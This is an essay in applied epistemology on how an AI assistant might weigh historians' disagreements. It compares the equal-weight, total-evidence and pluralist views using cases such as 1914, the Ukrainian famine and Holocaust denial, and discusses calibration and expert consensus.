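Elga (2007), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, concedes that a rule for handling disagreement gives incoherent advice if it can lead its followers to adopt a rival rule, because they can't both split the difference and stand firm over the same restaurant bill. He therefore gives ground on most subjects, but not on how to handle disagreement. To show that this exemption isn't arbitrary, Elga imagines a reader complaining that *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that tests products, always ranks itself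 first among consumer magazines. The editors can fairly answer that they can't recommend their own ratings of toasters while telling readers that a rival with different ratings is the better guide.

Not everyone accepts the exemption. Dixon makes the charge again in *No Hope for Conciliationism*, while Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, defends conciliationism as a working hypothesis that is "very much alive". In an interview with 3:16 AM, Christensen said he is significantly less confident in the conciliatory approach than he would be if all excellent epistemologists endorsed it, but he suspects he is still a little more confident than it permits.

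The charge matters little in practice for an assistant. A developer needs a rule for answering questions about the past that works for July 1914 and the Soviet famine, and can leave open whether that rule is also the correct theory of all rational belief.

### Holding to the evidence

Kelly at first defended the steadfast view. In the 2006 paper, he argued that someone who has examined the evidence thoroughly may keep a belief when a peer strongly disagrees, and that this may even be the only reasonable thing to do. The argument for this view is that a belief is reasonable when it fits the evidence, and a colleague's misreading does not change that evidence. Gordon-Reed, for example, could not have made the case in her book if she had averaged her credence with those of Jefferson's biographers.

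But the steadfast view allows a person who happens to be right to stay too confident, as a counterexample Kelly himself later supplied shows. A mathematician proves a famous conjecture and correctly recognises that her proof is sound. She shows it to many colleagues, taking care that they don't influence each other, and every one of them wrongly declares it unsound. She would be unreasonable to remain practically certain, because people do make mistakes in proofs and she now has a great deal of evidence that she made one. Kelly compares her to someone who has reasoned flawlessly while drunk, but who should still trust the reasoning less because of the drinking.

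Kelly's later position, the total-evidence view, counts both the original material, such as the proof or the archive, and the fact that particular competent people judged it as they did. Neither always outweighs the other. In the case of the historians at 0.2 and 0.8, their opposing opinions carry about equal weight, so the reasonable credence moves part of the way towards 0.5, but the documents still keep it below 0.5. This also answers Elga's argument about the hundred disagreements, because Kelly claims that how far one should move depends on the evidence in each dispute, not that one should favour oneself by a fixed amount in all of them.

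The total-evidence view easily explains why people can dismiss absurd opinions. If a diner announces that each share of the bill is $450, more than the whole table owes, his friends can ignore him however good his record is. Justin, adapting Kelly's case of a Holocaust denier, discusses a colleague who is normally sound on common historical knowledge but says that the Black Death never happened. Equal-weight theorists have to explain why nobody needs to move halfway towards the colleague's view. Christensen answers that with so extreme a claim, a joke or an ulterior motive is much likelier than an honest mistake. Kelly can simply point to the evidence for the plague. An assistant whose user insists that a well-documented massacre was invented is in much the same position, and has no reason to change its view.

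The weakness of the total-evidence view is that it is hard to apply. A historian who read the documents correctly should change their view less than one who misread them, but both believe they read them correctly, and Kelly offers no formula. A developer can't usefully instruct an assistant to defer less when it is right, but can require it to give its reasons. If the assistant says "60%" and cites the three documents it weighed most heavily, a reader can check whether they support that figure.

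Kelly also accepts that when enough peers reach their views independently, their opinions far outweigh the original evidence, and his view then leads to nearly the same conclusion as the equal-weight view. Historians don't reach their views independently, partly because they share teachers, but on most questions there are many of them and they know the sources well. So an assistant following either view would usually end up close to the majority. It would disagree with the majority mainly where the decisive evidence is strong and available to any careful reader, as it was for Gordon-Reed.

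### Averaging credences and combining odds

Averaging peers' probabilities can go badly wrong when the peers have different evidence, as they often do. Suppose two historians are undecided about whether a minister knew of a plot. One finds a letter in Vienna, the other finds a telegram in Moscow, and each now puts the probability that the minister knew at 0.8. Their average is also 0.8, as if the second find added nothing.

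The calculation is easier to follow in odds. A credence of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, so someone who began at even odds and reached 0.8 must have found evidence four times as likely to turn up if the minister knew as if he didn't. If the letter and the telegram are independent, in the sense that once we fix whether the minister knew, finding one makes the other no more or less likely, the two factors multiply. The two historians together should then reach odds of 16 to 1, a credence of 16/17 or about 0.94, which is higher than either reached alone.

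Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, state the rule for two credences *p* and *q* as *pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)). They call the effect synergy, and regard it as a fault of averaging that it can never produce it, since an average can't exceed the higher of the two figures. The rules also differ when the credences do:

| Two credences | Average | Combined odds |
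|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

In the second row, a colleague who has found nothing stays at 0.5. Averaging lowers the other historian's estimate to 0.65, whereas multiplying by even odds leaves it unchanged. In the third row, 0.4 is odds of 2 to 3, which is only mild evidence against the claim, and the other historian's odds of 4 to 1 in favour easily outweigh it.

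Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, use a coin of unknown bias to show the difference between averaging people's conclusions and multiplying them. Two people each toss the coin twenty times in private, and one gets five heads while the other gets fifteen. Averaging their conclusions produces a curve with two humps, one for a coin that favours tails and one for a coin that favours heads. Multiplying them produces a single peak in the middle, where someone who had seen all forty tosses, twenty of them heads, would put it.

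Multiplying misleads when the evidence is shared, because it counts the same evidence twice. In the last row of the table, the peers are the two from Kelly's example who both overrated the same evidence. Averaging leaves them at 0.8, while multiplying takes them to 0.95. Multiplying can also count a shared starting point twice. If both historians were at 0.8 before they opened any boxes, because they had learned from the same textbook, and neither has found anything since, they should stay at 0.8. Pettigrew and Weisberg handle this by dividing out the other person's starting odds. Here 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, and 4 times 4, divided by 4, is 4. Their exact results concern hypotheses about chances, such as a coin's bias, and Easwaran and colleagues offer their rule as a rule of thumb.

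Published historians mostly draw on overlapping evidence, and they write "convincing" or "far-fetched" rather than giving probabilities such as 0.8 or 0.1. An assistant that turned such words into numbers and multiplied them would quickly reach near-certainty with very little justification. It should check which sources each historian used before it treats two opinions as separate pieces of evidence.

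### Can an assistant be a historian's peer?

All of this assumes that the assistant's own judgment deserves some weight. King (2012), in *Disagreement*, argues that a good peer is hard to find even among people. Of Kelly's two conditions for being a peer, one favors counting an assistant as a peer and the other counts against it.

An assistant may well know more of the published argument than any one historian. It can draw on scholarship in dozens of languages, and a specialist on the July crisis may never have read a book on the Ottoman grain trade. But it knows mainly what someone has digitised. The US National Archives holds more than 13 billion pages of paper records, and only a small fraction of them are online. Many recent monographs are also behind paywalls or exist only in print. Digitisation distorts human research as well. Ian Milligan, in *Illusionary Order* (2013), found that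 dissertations in Canadian history cited the *Toronto Star* about ten times as often in 2010 as in 1998, after its back issues had become searchable online. A historian can correct for this by going to an archive and reading records nobody has scanned. An assistant can rarely do that, and it can't feel that a page is on the wrong paper or notice that someone has cut a sheet out of a file.

The second condition covers intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. By late 2026 few people would exclude the best models for lack of intelligence. Their reliability is more doubtful, since chatbots have invented a wartime diary for Jordan Sand. Bias is also hard to rule out, because an assistant's sense of what is plausible comes largely from what people wrote about most, much of it in English.

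Elga instead defines a peer as someone equally likely to be right if the two disagree. That would avoid comparing virtues, but it requires a track record like that of Christensen's diners, and no assistant has one for disputed history.

Whether an assistant counts as a peer therefore depends on the question. In 1440 Lorenzo Valla showed that the Donation of Constantine, in which the emperor supposedly gave the popes power over the western empire, was a forgery. Part of his evidence was that its Latin contained words no one in fourth-century Rome would have used. An assistant could plausibly be a peer on arguments like this, which need wide reading and attention to a text anyone can obtain, and on arithmetic, such as checking whether a death toll fits the census. But it should defer to people who have handled the papers when the question is whether a marginal note is in Stalin's hand or why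 a file has a gap.

An assistant's opinion also adds less evidence than it appears to. Kelly quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation nearly all accepted a certain distinction about truth and meaning, while those trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. A student who believes something because a teacher does adds no new evidence to the teacher's opinion. Likewise, an assistant that thinks Germany was chiefly to blame for 1914 because most of the books it learned from lean that way adds no new evidence to those books, even if it gives ten million users the same figure.

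Theodore Everett distinguishes believing what is most probable on all one's evidence, including what peers and authorities think, from judging on objective evidence and argument alone. He thinks the first generally serves individuals in the short run, while the second serves both individuals and groups over time, because a group learns little from members who merely repeat each other. An assistant could report both judgments, saying for example that it would give a claim a 40% chance based on the documents alone, but gives it 65% because most historians who have worked in the archives accept it. The user would get the better estimate, and a historian could see what, if anything, the assistant has contributed.

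### How anyone could check a stated 70%

A person or system is calibrated if stated confidence matches results, so that about 70% of the claims made with 70% confidence turn out true. Anthropic asks for calibrated confidence in its constitution for its Claude models. Calibration is hard to check in history because historical claims are rarely confirmed or refuted later.

Christensen's meteorologists can compare themselves by Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened, counting 1 for rain and 0 for none. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, and a lower average is better. This works because everyone knows by the next evening whether it rained, whereas no later event will settle a claim about why Austria-Hungary wanted war.

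Even when answers exist, a fair test needs many of them. If an assistant gives each of twenty claims a 70% chance of being true, fourteen should be true, but the count could easily be eleven or seventeen by luck even if the assistant is perfectly calibrated. Developers usually get enough answers by using exam questions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice tests and became much less so after the training that turned it into an assistant. Those tests had answer keys. Developers could build a key for history from what most historians think, but matching it would only show that the assistant agrees with historians, and the second view allows it to disagree with them.

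Defenders of the view can reply that new documents and scientific findings sometimes do test historians' conclusions. In the 1970s and 1980s some historians suspected that South Korea had provoked the war of 1950, or that Kim Il Sung had attacked largely on his own initiative. Soviet documents that Boris Yeltsin gave to South Korea in 1994 recorded Kim's repeated requests to invade and Stalin's consent early in 1950. Some of Richard III's defenders had dismissed his crooked back as Tudor propaganda, until archaeologists found his skeleton in Leicester in 2012 with a severely curved spine. In 1998 Eugene Foster and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a male-line descendant of Sally Hemings's son Eston carried the same rare Y-chromosome type as descendants of Jefferson's uncle, and that descendants of the family of Jefferson's nephews did not.

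These cases are real checks, but a skewed sample. They concern who fathered a child or who approved an invasion, and seldom motive or responsibility. The Soviet papers show that Stalin agreed to Kim's plan after refusing it the year before, but historians still argue about why he changed his mind. Even the DNA result fits any man in Jefferson's male line, so the case for Thomas himself also rests on the older evidence about where he was and when. An assistant that is well calibrated on paternity could still be badly calibrated on the causes of wars, and cases like these would not reveal it.

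Another problem is that today's assistants have already read how these disputes were resolved, so a fair test would have to concern outcomes that nobody knows yet. In 1977, for example, a federal judge sealed the FBI's surveillance recordings of Martin Luther King for fifty years. Historians disagree about how far to trust the FBI staff's written summaries of them. An assistant could estimate now how likely a particular summary is to be accurate, and researchers could score the estimate if the recordings become public.

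Anyone can test whether an assistant's probabilities are consistent. If it gives 70% to the claim that Jefferson was the father and, in a separate chat, 45% to the claim that somebody else was, the two total more than 100%, so at least one is wrong, whoever the father was. Consistency doesn't prove calibration, since an assistant can be consistently mistaken. For most disputed history, a stated 70% summarises the assistant's judgement and has no track record behind it, so its value depends on the reasons given with it.

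If a user asked whether the Soviet famine in Ukraine was a genocide, an assistant that followed this view might answer as below. The figure is only an illustration.

> By January 1933, Stalin was probably using hunger to break Ukrainians as a nation, and not only to collect grain, though I am only about 60% confident. I think so because an order that month barred starving peasants from leaving Ukraine. I am not more confident because grain quotas were cut, Kazakhstan also suffered mass deaths, and no document states such an aim. Many specialists would disagree with me.

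## The case for setting out rival accounts without grading them

Under the third view, an assistant tells the reader who holds each account of an event, what evidence they rely on and what their critics reply. It states dates and other uncontested facts plainly, but it doesn't say which account most historians accept or which one it finds most convincing. Pluralists, who hold this view, think that much of history is interpretation and that counting an interpretation's supporters is a poor way to judge it.

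### Disagreement that more documents may not end

In July 1942 the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101, most of them middle-aged and from Hamburg, shot about 1,500 Jews from the Polish village of Józefów. Their commander had first offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it, and only about a dozen stepped out. Christopher Browning, in *Ordinary Men* (1992), and Daniel Goldhagen, in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), both relied heavily on statements the men later gave to West German investigators. Browning attributed the killing mainly to conformity and deference to authority, while Goldhagen attributed it to a murderous hatred of Jews that he thought ran through German culture.

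Goldhagen and Browning agreed on what Reserve Police Battalion 101 did, but not on how to treat the men's testimony in their own favour. Goldhagen discarded such testimony unless other evidence confirmed it. Browning used some of it with caution, and objected that Goldhagen's rule removed most of the evidence that could have counted against his thesis. More testimony of this kind wouldn't necessarily settle the disagreement, because each historian would judge it by his own rule.

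The philosopher Helen Longino has a general explanation for disputes like this. Evidence supports a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions, and some of these have no evidence behind them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), she thinks the only check on such assumptions is criticism from other people, including people who don't share them. Miller notes that she accepts that rational dissent can be permanent when the two sides start from incompatible assumptions. Philip Kitcher denies this, and in *The Third Way* (2002) he finds her favoured version of pluralism "unclear and unmotivated". Who is right about permanence hardly matters for an assistant, because a dispute that has lasted a century probably won't be settled in the user's lifetime.

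Miriam Solomon, another philosopher of science, values dissent because each rival theory may explain something the others don't. She holds that a scientific community acts irrationally if it drops a theory that has successes of its own, and that people who stay loyal to an unpopular theory keep its evidence from being overlooked. Many specialists found Goldhagen's explanation far too simple, but he drew attention to cruelty that no order required and to photographs in which the killers posed with their victims. Any better explanation has to account for this evidence, and an answer that reported only the majority's verdict on his book would probably omit it.

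Solomon also studied the US National Institutes of Health conferences where panels wrote consensus statements on medical questions. According to Miller, she concluded that such a statement is premature when the evidence is insufficient and redundant when it is clear, and that the institutes usually missed the short period in between. A pluralist could make the same objection to grading historical accounts. But a statement that is redundant for specialists may still inform other people. Solomon found that the conferences mostly passed on an existing consensus to doctors, insurers and the public, and someone who asks an assistant about the past is usually in the public's position.

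Longino and Solomon write mainly about the sciences, but historians describe their own work in similar terms. The American Historical Association's *Statement on Standards of Professional Conduct* (2023) calls disagreement vital to the profession and holds that no single account could end the debate about the past. One reason is that later events add to what is true of earlier ones. Roth's *Back to the Future* (2016) recalls the philosopher Arthur Danto's example that the Thirty Years War began in 1618. This is true of 1618, but even a perfect observer could not have known it that year. Similarly, nobody in March 1930 could have known that Germany's last majority government before Hitler had just fallen.

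### One answer for millions of readers

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that an unpopular opinion may turn out to be true, or to contain part of the truth. He added that even if the opinion is false, people who never hear anyone defend it come to hold the accepted view as a prejudice, without knowing the reasons for that view. He wanted people to hear opposing arguments from those who believe them, and not only from teachers who set out to refute them.

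A reader who learns that "most historians" reject an account has less reason to read it, even though the account hasn't been silenced. Readers discouraged by one reviewer can find another, but an assistant may tell millions of people nearly the same thing. That is a reason to worry even about a developer that, like OpenAI, professes a commitment to intellectual freedom.

Some computer models of research communities support this worry. Kevin Zollman compared communities in which every researcher hears every result with communities in which each researcher hears from only two neighbours. The less connected communities took longer to agree but more often agreed on the right answer, because a few misleading early results couldn't turn everyone away from the better hypothesis at once. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarita Rosenstock and colleagues later found that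 this advantage nearly disappears if the community is larger or the better hypothesis is clearly better. The models concern researchers choosing what to test, so they would apply most directly to students who ask an assistant which topics are still worth a thesis.

Experiments with people also provide some evidence. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) had people write very short stories, some using ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories that used the model's ideas higher on average, but those stories were also more alike. The study only covered fiction, and people may be less suggestible about the causes of a war than about the plot of a story.

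But Mill expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as knowledge improved, and he thought this was mostly a good thing. He regretted that people would lose practice in defending what they believed, and he wished teachers would find a substitute, such as the way Socrates questioned people about things they thought they knew. An assistant could offer that kind of questioning and still say that a claim is settled. So Mill gives an assistant a strong reason to explain the arguments against a view, but little reason to hide how many historians accept it.

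### Whether anyone can rank interpretations

Peter Novick, Hayden White and Jouni-Matti Kuukkanen each claim something narrower than that nobody can rank historical interpretations, though all three can seem to support that broader claim.

Novick's *That Noble Dream* (1988), a history of how American historians pursued objectivity, shows that their ideas of what was objective shifted with wars and politics, and that by the 1980s the profession had split into groups with little in common. Novick called the ideal of objectivity confused and declined to call it true or false. His book is a good reason to ask what besides evidence made historians agree at a given time. It doesn't follow that all accounts are equally good, and Novick defended some historians' theses against their critics.

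In *Metahistory* (1973), White argued that historians shape events into a romance, comedy, tragedy or satire rather than finding these plots in the records. Jules Michelet wrote the French Revolution as a romance, while Alexis de Tocqueville saw European history as a tragedy. White thought the best grounds for preferring one such perspective to another are ultimately moral or aesthetic. But in a 1992 essay on Nazism, he accepted that people can rank competing narratives by how faithful they are to the facts, how much they cover and how coherent their arguments are. He added that the facts would justify rejecting a comic or pastoral story of the Third Reich.

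Of the three, Kuukkanen is the most explicit that ranking is possible. In the *Coda* to his 2015 book, he writes that historians' works can be "evaluated and ranked rationally", even though he thinks that phrases such as "the thaw in the Cold War" group many facts together without naming anything in the past that could make them true. Roth lists Kuukkanen's criteria for judging such phrases: how well the facts exemplify them, and their coherence, comprehensiveness, scope and originality. The number of historians who agree isn't on the list. Kuukkanen tries out his approach on Clark's *The Sleepwalkers*, among other books.

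Roth objects that Kuukkanen wants standards that hold across communities but explains justification as a social practice of giving reasons. What counts as rational then depends on what the other participants leave unchallenged. If Roth is right, historians' opinions matter to whether an interpretation is justified, and readers have good reason to want to know them.

None of the three writers, then, gives an assistant a reason to avoid comparing accounts, and their work supports making the comparison on grounds other than popularity. For instance, an assistant could point out that Clark covers decisions in more capitals than Fischer does, while Fischer says more about pressures inside Germany.

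### How Wikipedia does it

Wikipedia is the main working precedent for this approach. Its volunteer writers often disagree but have to share a page. An early version of its neutral point of view policy proposed that "to avoid endless edit wars" they should present each view fairly, in terms its supporters could more or less accept, without asserting that any of them was correct.

The rules have since become more detailed. Editors describe disputes without taking part in them. They attribute a contested claim to the people who make it but, like IPCC authors, state an uncontested fact without a qualifier. When about equally prominent reliable sources contradict each other, editors describe both positions, preferably using works that survey the dispute without joining it. On 1914, that means relying more on Mulligan's survey than on Clark or Hastings. A view that is more prominent in reliable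 sources gets more space, regardless of what the public or the editors think.

Another rule requires an editor who writes that most scholars hold a view to cite a reliable source that directly says so. Citing five books that all take the view isn't enough, because the editor chose them. Without a suitable source, the editor has to attribute the view to named people.

An assistant could adopt this rule whichever of the three views it followed. It could then say that "most historians now think the First World War was avoidable", because Mombauer says this in her review of the debate. It could not call German responsibility the majority view based only on its own reading.

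This caution means that Wikipedia's editors give up the main advantage of weighing the evidence themselves. In a 2003 message to other editors, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales wrote that a view held by an extremely small minority doesn't belong in the encyclopedia, even if it is true and the editor can prove it. An editor who had spotted the flaw in the Jefferson biographers' case before anyone published it would have had to leave it out of the article.

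### Why proportion is a kind of grade

In his message, Wales also explained how to recognise the other kinds of view. A majority view should be easy to find in standard reference works, and a significant minority view should have prominent supporters whom an editor can name. Editors therefore have to decide whether each view belongs to a majority, a significant minority or a tiny minority before they can divide up the space on a page.

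Readers can't see why an answer gives 150 words to one account and 50 to another. An attentive reader may guess that more historians accept the first, when it might just be more complicated. Saying that "most" historians accept an account is shorter and harder to misread than implying it through length.

Even an assistant that gives every account the same number of words has to decide how many accounts there are. Suppose an answer about 1914 sets out five, which put the main responsibility on Germany, Austria-Hungary, Russia, Serbia, or all the powers together. A reader who assumes they are equally well supported will put the chance that Germany was mainly responsible at one in five. If the assistant then splits the case against Russia into two versions, that estimate falls to one in six, even though historians' views haven't changed.

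Much also depends on whose views count, as a dispute over a current event shows. In 2025 Wikipedia's article "Gaza genocide" stated in the encyclopedia's own voice that Israel was committing genocide. Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales objected that the claim was "highly contested", according to Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025). Israel National News reported that he wanted the article to open by saying that some governments, NGOs and legal bodies had made the charge and others had rejected it. Many editors defended the existing wording, which they had reached after long debate. More than 40 advocacy groups accused Wales and his fellow founder Larry Sanger of attempted censorship and genocide denial, according to NationofChange's *Wikipedia founders face backlash over push to rewrite ‘Gaza genocide’ entry* (2025).

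Wales counted governments among those whose views the article should report, while the article's defenders gave more weight to UN investigators and to scholars of genocide and international law. Editors can't settle that argument with a rule of proportion, because they have to know whose views to weigh before they can apply the rule.

### Where admissible accounts end

The main objection to setting out accounts without grading them is that one of them may be denial. An assistant that did this for the Holocaust would put deniers next to historians as if they were two schools of thought. Wikipedia's policy warns against this with the example of a sentence that sets the Nazi-hunter Simon Wiesenthal against the denier David Irving. Naming one person on each side makes the two views look equally supported, and experiments on false balance suggest that such pairings mislead people.

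Pluralists can reply that their method applies only to accounts that meet scholarly standards. The American Historical Association praises disagreement but warns that interpretations are not all equally valid. Its standards forbid historians to invent evidence, misrepresent sources or leave out evidence against their own interpretation. Irving did not meet those standards. In 2000 a British judge, ruling on Irving's libel suit against the historian Deborah Lipstadt, found that Irving had persistently and deliberately misrepresented historical evidence. Browning and Goldhagen both belong in an answer about the police battalion, whatever one thinks of Goldhagen's conclusion.

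The reply avoids the view's worst result, but it requires an assistant to grade accounts at least as admissible or inadmissible.

Longino would let every perspective into the discussion at first, but a perspective would lose its equal standing if its supporters stopped responding to criticism. Miller describes Alvin Goldman's objection that these conditions might admit creationists who run their own peer-reviewed journals if read generously, and might exclude biologists who refuse to argue with creationists if read strictly. A similar case arose in the study of history, where an American organisation of Holocaust deniers published the *Journal of Historical Review* from 1980 to 2002. It had footnotes and looked much like an academic journal.

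Wikipedia's page on frequently misinterpreted sourcing policy suggests asking whether "a body of scholarly historians" checked a work. That question excludes the deniers' journal, but it lets the profession decide who belongs to it. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner offer a different test, which Miller also describes. They count dissent as harmful if wrongly rejecting the accepted view would have severe consequences, the dissenting research breaks established standards, and it protects producers at the expense of a public that bears most of the risk. Their test works well for tobacco or climate research. Arguments about the distant past seldom involve producers in this sense, so for history the test relies mostly on established standards.

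Those standards don't always give a clear answer either. In *The Collapse of the Weimar Republic* (1981), David Abraham argued that conflicts among German industrialists and landowners helped make Hitler's rise possible. Other historians found many misquotations and wrong citations in the book, and some accused him of fabrication. He admitted mistakes but denied fraud, and later left the profession for law. Novick took his side and, as Roth notes, defended the thesis despite the flaws in the evidence. An assistant in 1985 would have had to decide whether Abraham's account was admissible while historians were still arguing about it.

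Drawing the line too tightly can also exclude sound accounts. Fawn Brodie argued in a 1974 biography that Jefferson had children with Sally Hemings, and leading Jefferson scholars dismissed her book. An assistant that deferred to them would have left out the account that DNA evidence later supported. An assistant would do better to apply Tucker's test for revisionism, which concerns how writers treat evidence. It should also tell the user when it has left an account out and why, even though this amounts to grading the account.

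In the case of the Soviet famine in Ukraine, this test rules out the old official claim that there was no famine, but none of the historians who disagree about genocide. Asked whether it was one, an assistant that followed the third view might answer:

> Andrea Graziosi and Norman Naimark argue that Stalin used the famine, which killed millions in Ukraine, to break the Ukrainians as a nation, citing measures such as the order that stopped starving peasants from leaving. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft find no evidence that he set out to starve Ukrainians, and note that Moscow cut the grain quotas several times and sent some grain back in 1933. Michael Ellman argues that the answer depends on how strictly one reads the legal definition of genocide.

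## Does agreement among historians show that a claim is true?

If an assistant tells a user that historians agree on the cause of a famine, the user will normally take this as a reason to believe the historians. Grading expert agreement is useful mainly because readers make this inference, and pluralists distrust grades partly because they think it is often a bad inference. People can agree because they know something, but also because they fear punishment, share a prejudice or learned from the same textbook. Tucker, who proposed the test for revisionism, has also tried to work out when agreement among historians is good evidence that they are right.

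### Tucker's argument

Tucker (2004), in *Consensus and Historiographic Knowledge*, treats a consensus as a fact that needs an explanation. If fear, bias and coincidence are poor explanations of why historians agree, shared knowledge is the best one left. People reason this way every day. As Miller points out in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), someone who hears squeaking in the kitchen, finds chewed cheese and sees a hole under the cupboard reasonably concludes that there is a mouse. The conclusion could be wrong, but it explains the facts better than the alternatives. Outsiders can check Tucker's conditions without training in medieval Latin or Ottoman tax records, because the conditions concern the people who agree.

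Tucker's first condition is that nobody has coerced the group. Soviet biologists risked being sent to a labour camp if they rejected Trofim Lysenko's theory of heredity, so their support for it was no evidence that it was true.

The group must also be "uniquely heterogeneous", in Tucker's phrase, meaning that it is mixed and that no rival belief has an equally mixed following. He compares this with a controlled experiment. If the people who hold a belief have no politics, religion, nationality or interest in common, none of those things can explain why they all hold it. The historians who accept that the Holocaust happened are Jewish and Gentile, German and British, left-wing and right-wing, while Tucker describes the deniers as exclusively Nazis and Nazi sympathisers. He applies the same test to the national epics that forgers passed off as ancient in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.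 The historians who defended each forgery belonged to the nation it flattered. Tomáš Masaryk, later the first president of Czechoslovakia, helped to expose the Czech forgeries even though he led the Czech national movement, so his verdict is hard to attribute to bias.

Finally, the group must be large. Godfrey (2025), in *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus*, quotes Tucker's example of four scientists who agree about a problem but who may be a professor, her assistant, her former student and a junior colleague who needs her vote to get tenure. Tucker thinks a few hundred people spread across countries, institutions and professions are usually enough. When only a handful of experts work on a topic, they may well know the answer, but their agreement can't show an outsider that they do. The outsider has to follow their reasoning instead.

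This last condition limits the argument more in history than in climate science. Hundreds of historians have written about July 1914, but grain prices in one Ottoman province may have been studied by only three specialists, one of whom taught the other two. An assistant that finds that all three agree can fairly say so, but it should also give their reasons.

In his book, Tucker allows for some dissent, provided that the dissenters are alike enough for a shared bias to explain their view. His example is creationism, which he attributes to a narrow group of mostly American Protestants, whereas people of many faiths and of none accept evolution. Godfrey, a blogger who writes about biblical studies, recommends Tucker's conditions to outsiders as a rule of thumb and then asks whether Jesus existed. He complains that critics portray everyone who doubts it as an atheist with a grudge, when the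 doubters include Buddhists and even some Christians. One of his readers objected that people would argue about who the claim's supporters are instead of about the claim itself.

Whether dissenters look alike depends partly on who describes them, so it is safer to look first at the people who agree. Scholars who accept that Jesus existed include Jews, agnostics and atheists as well as Christians, and this range of beliefs counts for more than any description of the dissenters.

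### Disagreement and opinion

In *Historiographic Opinion*, another chapter of the book, Tucker also argues that when free and varied historians who use the same methods keep disagreeing, the best explanation is that they don't know the answer. They have opinions, by which he means hypotheses that the evidence supports no better than rival ones. He doubts that ideology explains most such disputes, since historians with similar backgrounds disagree all the time.

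Some opinions are still better supported than others, because the evidence can rule out many hypotheses even when it leaves several plausible. Most historians have given up the idea that impersonal forces carried Europe into war in 1914, but the same documents are consistent with several accounts of which governments were most responsible.

Tucker separates opinion from interpretation, which involves value judgements. In the introduction to *Our Knowledge of the Past*, he gives the example of two historians who agree about what the New Deal was, what caused it and what it did. One sees a more humane and secure country, and the other sees a loss of self-reliance. The first writes more about the living standards of the unemployed, and the second about the size of the federal government. More evidence wouldn't settle their dispute, because they disagree about values.

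A reviewer of Tucker's book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* praises its argument from consensus but finds its account of disagreement less compelling, and rejects its sharp line between knowledge and interpretation. The debate over 1914 supports the reviewer on this last point. Historians who call a government "responsible" for the war are partly describing what its ministers did and partly judging what they were entitled to do, and they seldom separate the two.

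Disagreement among historians may show only that the profession as a whole hasn't reached knowledge, and one side may already have it. In his 2024 book *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, Miller similarly argues that a stubborn minority doesn't by itself prevent the majority view from being knowledge. An assistant that finds historians divided should therefore write "historians disagree" and not "nobody knows", which is a much stronger claim.

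### Can separate biases add up to a consensus?

Miriam Solomon makes the main objection to Tucker. She argues from the history of science that scientists often reach a consensus by accident. One scientist accepts a theory because a famous colleague does, another because it suits their religion, and a third because it is easy to work with. If enough of these influences happen to favor the same theory, a mixed and uncoerced group will agree on it without anyone having good grounds.

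Tucker replies that this would take too many coincidences. Suppose a profession has ten groups, each with its own bias that gives it an 80% chance of accepting some claim. If the biases work independently, all ten groups will accept the claim only about 11% of the time.

Miller thinks this is the wrong target, because a consensus doesn't require everyone to agree. In his example, each of 100 people has a 95% chance of believing something. All 100 will believe it less than 1% of the time, but more than 90 will believe it about 97% of the time. Likewise, at least eight of the ten groups will accept the claim about 68% of the time. But this result depends on every group being biased in the same direction. If each group were as likely to reject the claim as to accept it, eight or more would accept it only about 5% of the time.

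So the dispute is about how often unrelated biases lead to the same conclusion, and Miller gives a real case in which they did. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the rival theory that bacteria caused them. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies were selling antacids that patients had to keep taking, and had little reason to promote a single course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium and then cured himself, and in 2005 he and Robin Warren won a Nobel Prize for showing that the consensus was wrong.

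In 2014 Tucker conceded that his multiplication applies only when agreement is complete. He still held that, other things being equal, one common cause explains a consensus better than many separate ones. He proposed looking for that cause by comparing historians with other people of the same nationality, religion and politics, much as medical researchers compare treated patients with similar untreated ones. If only the historians hold the belief, those shared traits can't account for it. The remaining explanations are expertise and a bias peculiar to the profession, such as biographers' fondness for their subjects.

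### Looking at the evidence as well

In his own account, Miller keeps the form of Tucker's argument but changes the conditions. He wants to exclude three kinds of consensus. In the first, people agree in public for reasons other than truth. In 1956, for example, leading American geneticists signed a joint report on radiation that hid serious disagreements about safe doses, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject. In the second, people are right by luck, like someone who reads the correct time from a stopped watch. In the third, the available evidence or a common prejudice misleads everyone.

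To exclude these, Miller first requires that the people who agree mean the same thing and share basic standards of evidence. He cites the document governments adopted at the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, which relied on terms such as "women's empowerment" that each delegation could interpret in its own way. Historians who all call Germany "responsible" for the outbreak of war in 1914 may likewise agree on very little if one means that its leaders planned the war and another means that they accepted the risk of one.

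Next, several kinds of evidence must appear to support the claim, without anyone ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. Miller thinks this is what Tucker really wants from a mixed group. People of different backgrounds tend to use different methods, but not always, so it is better to check the evidence directly.

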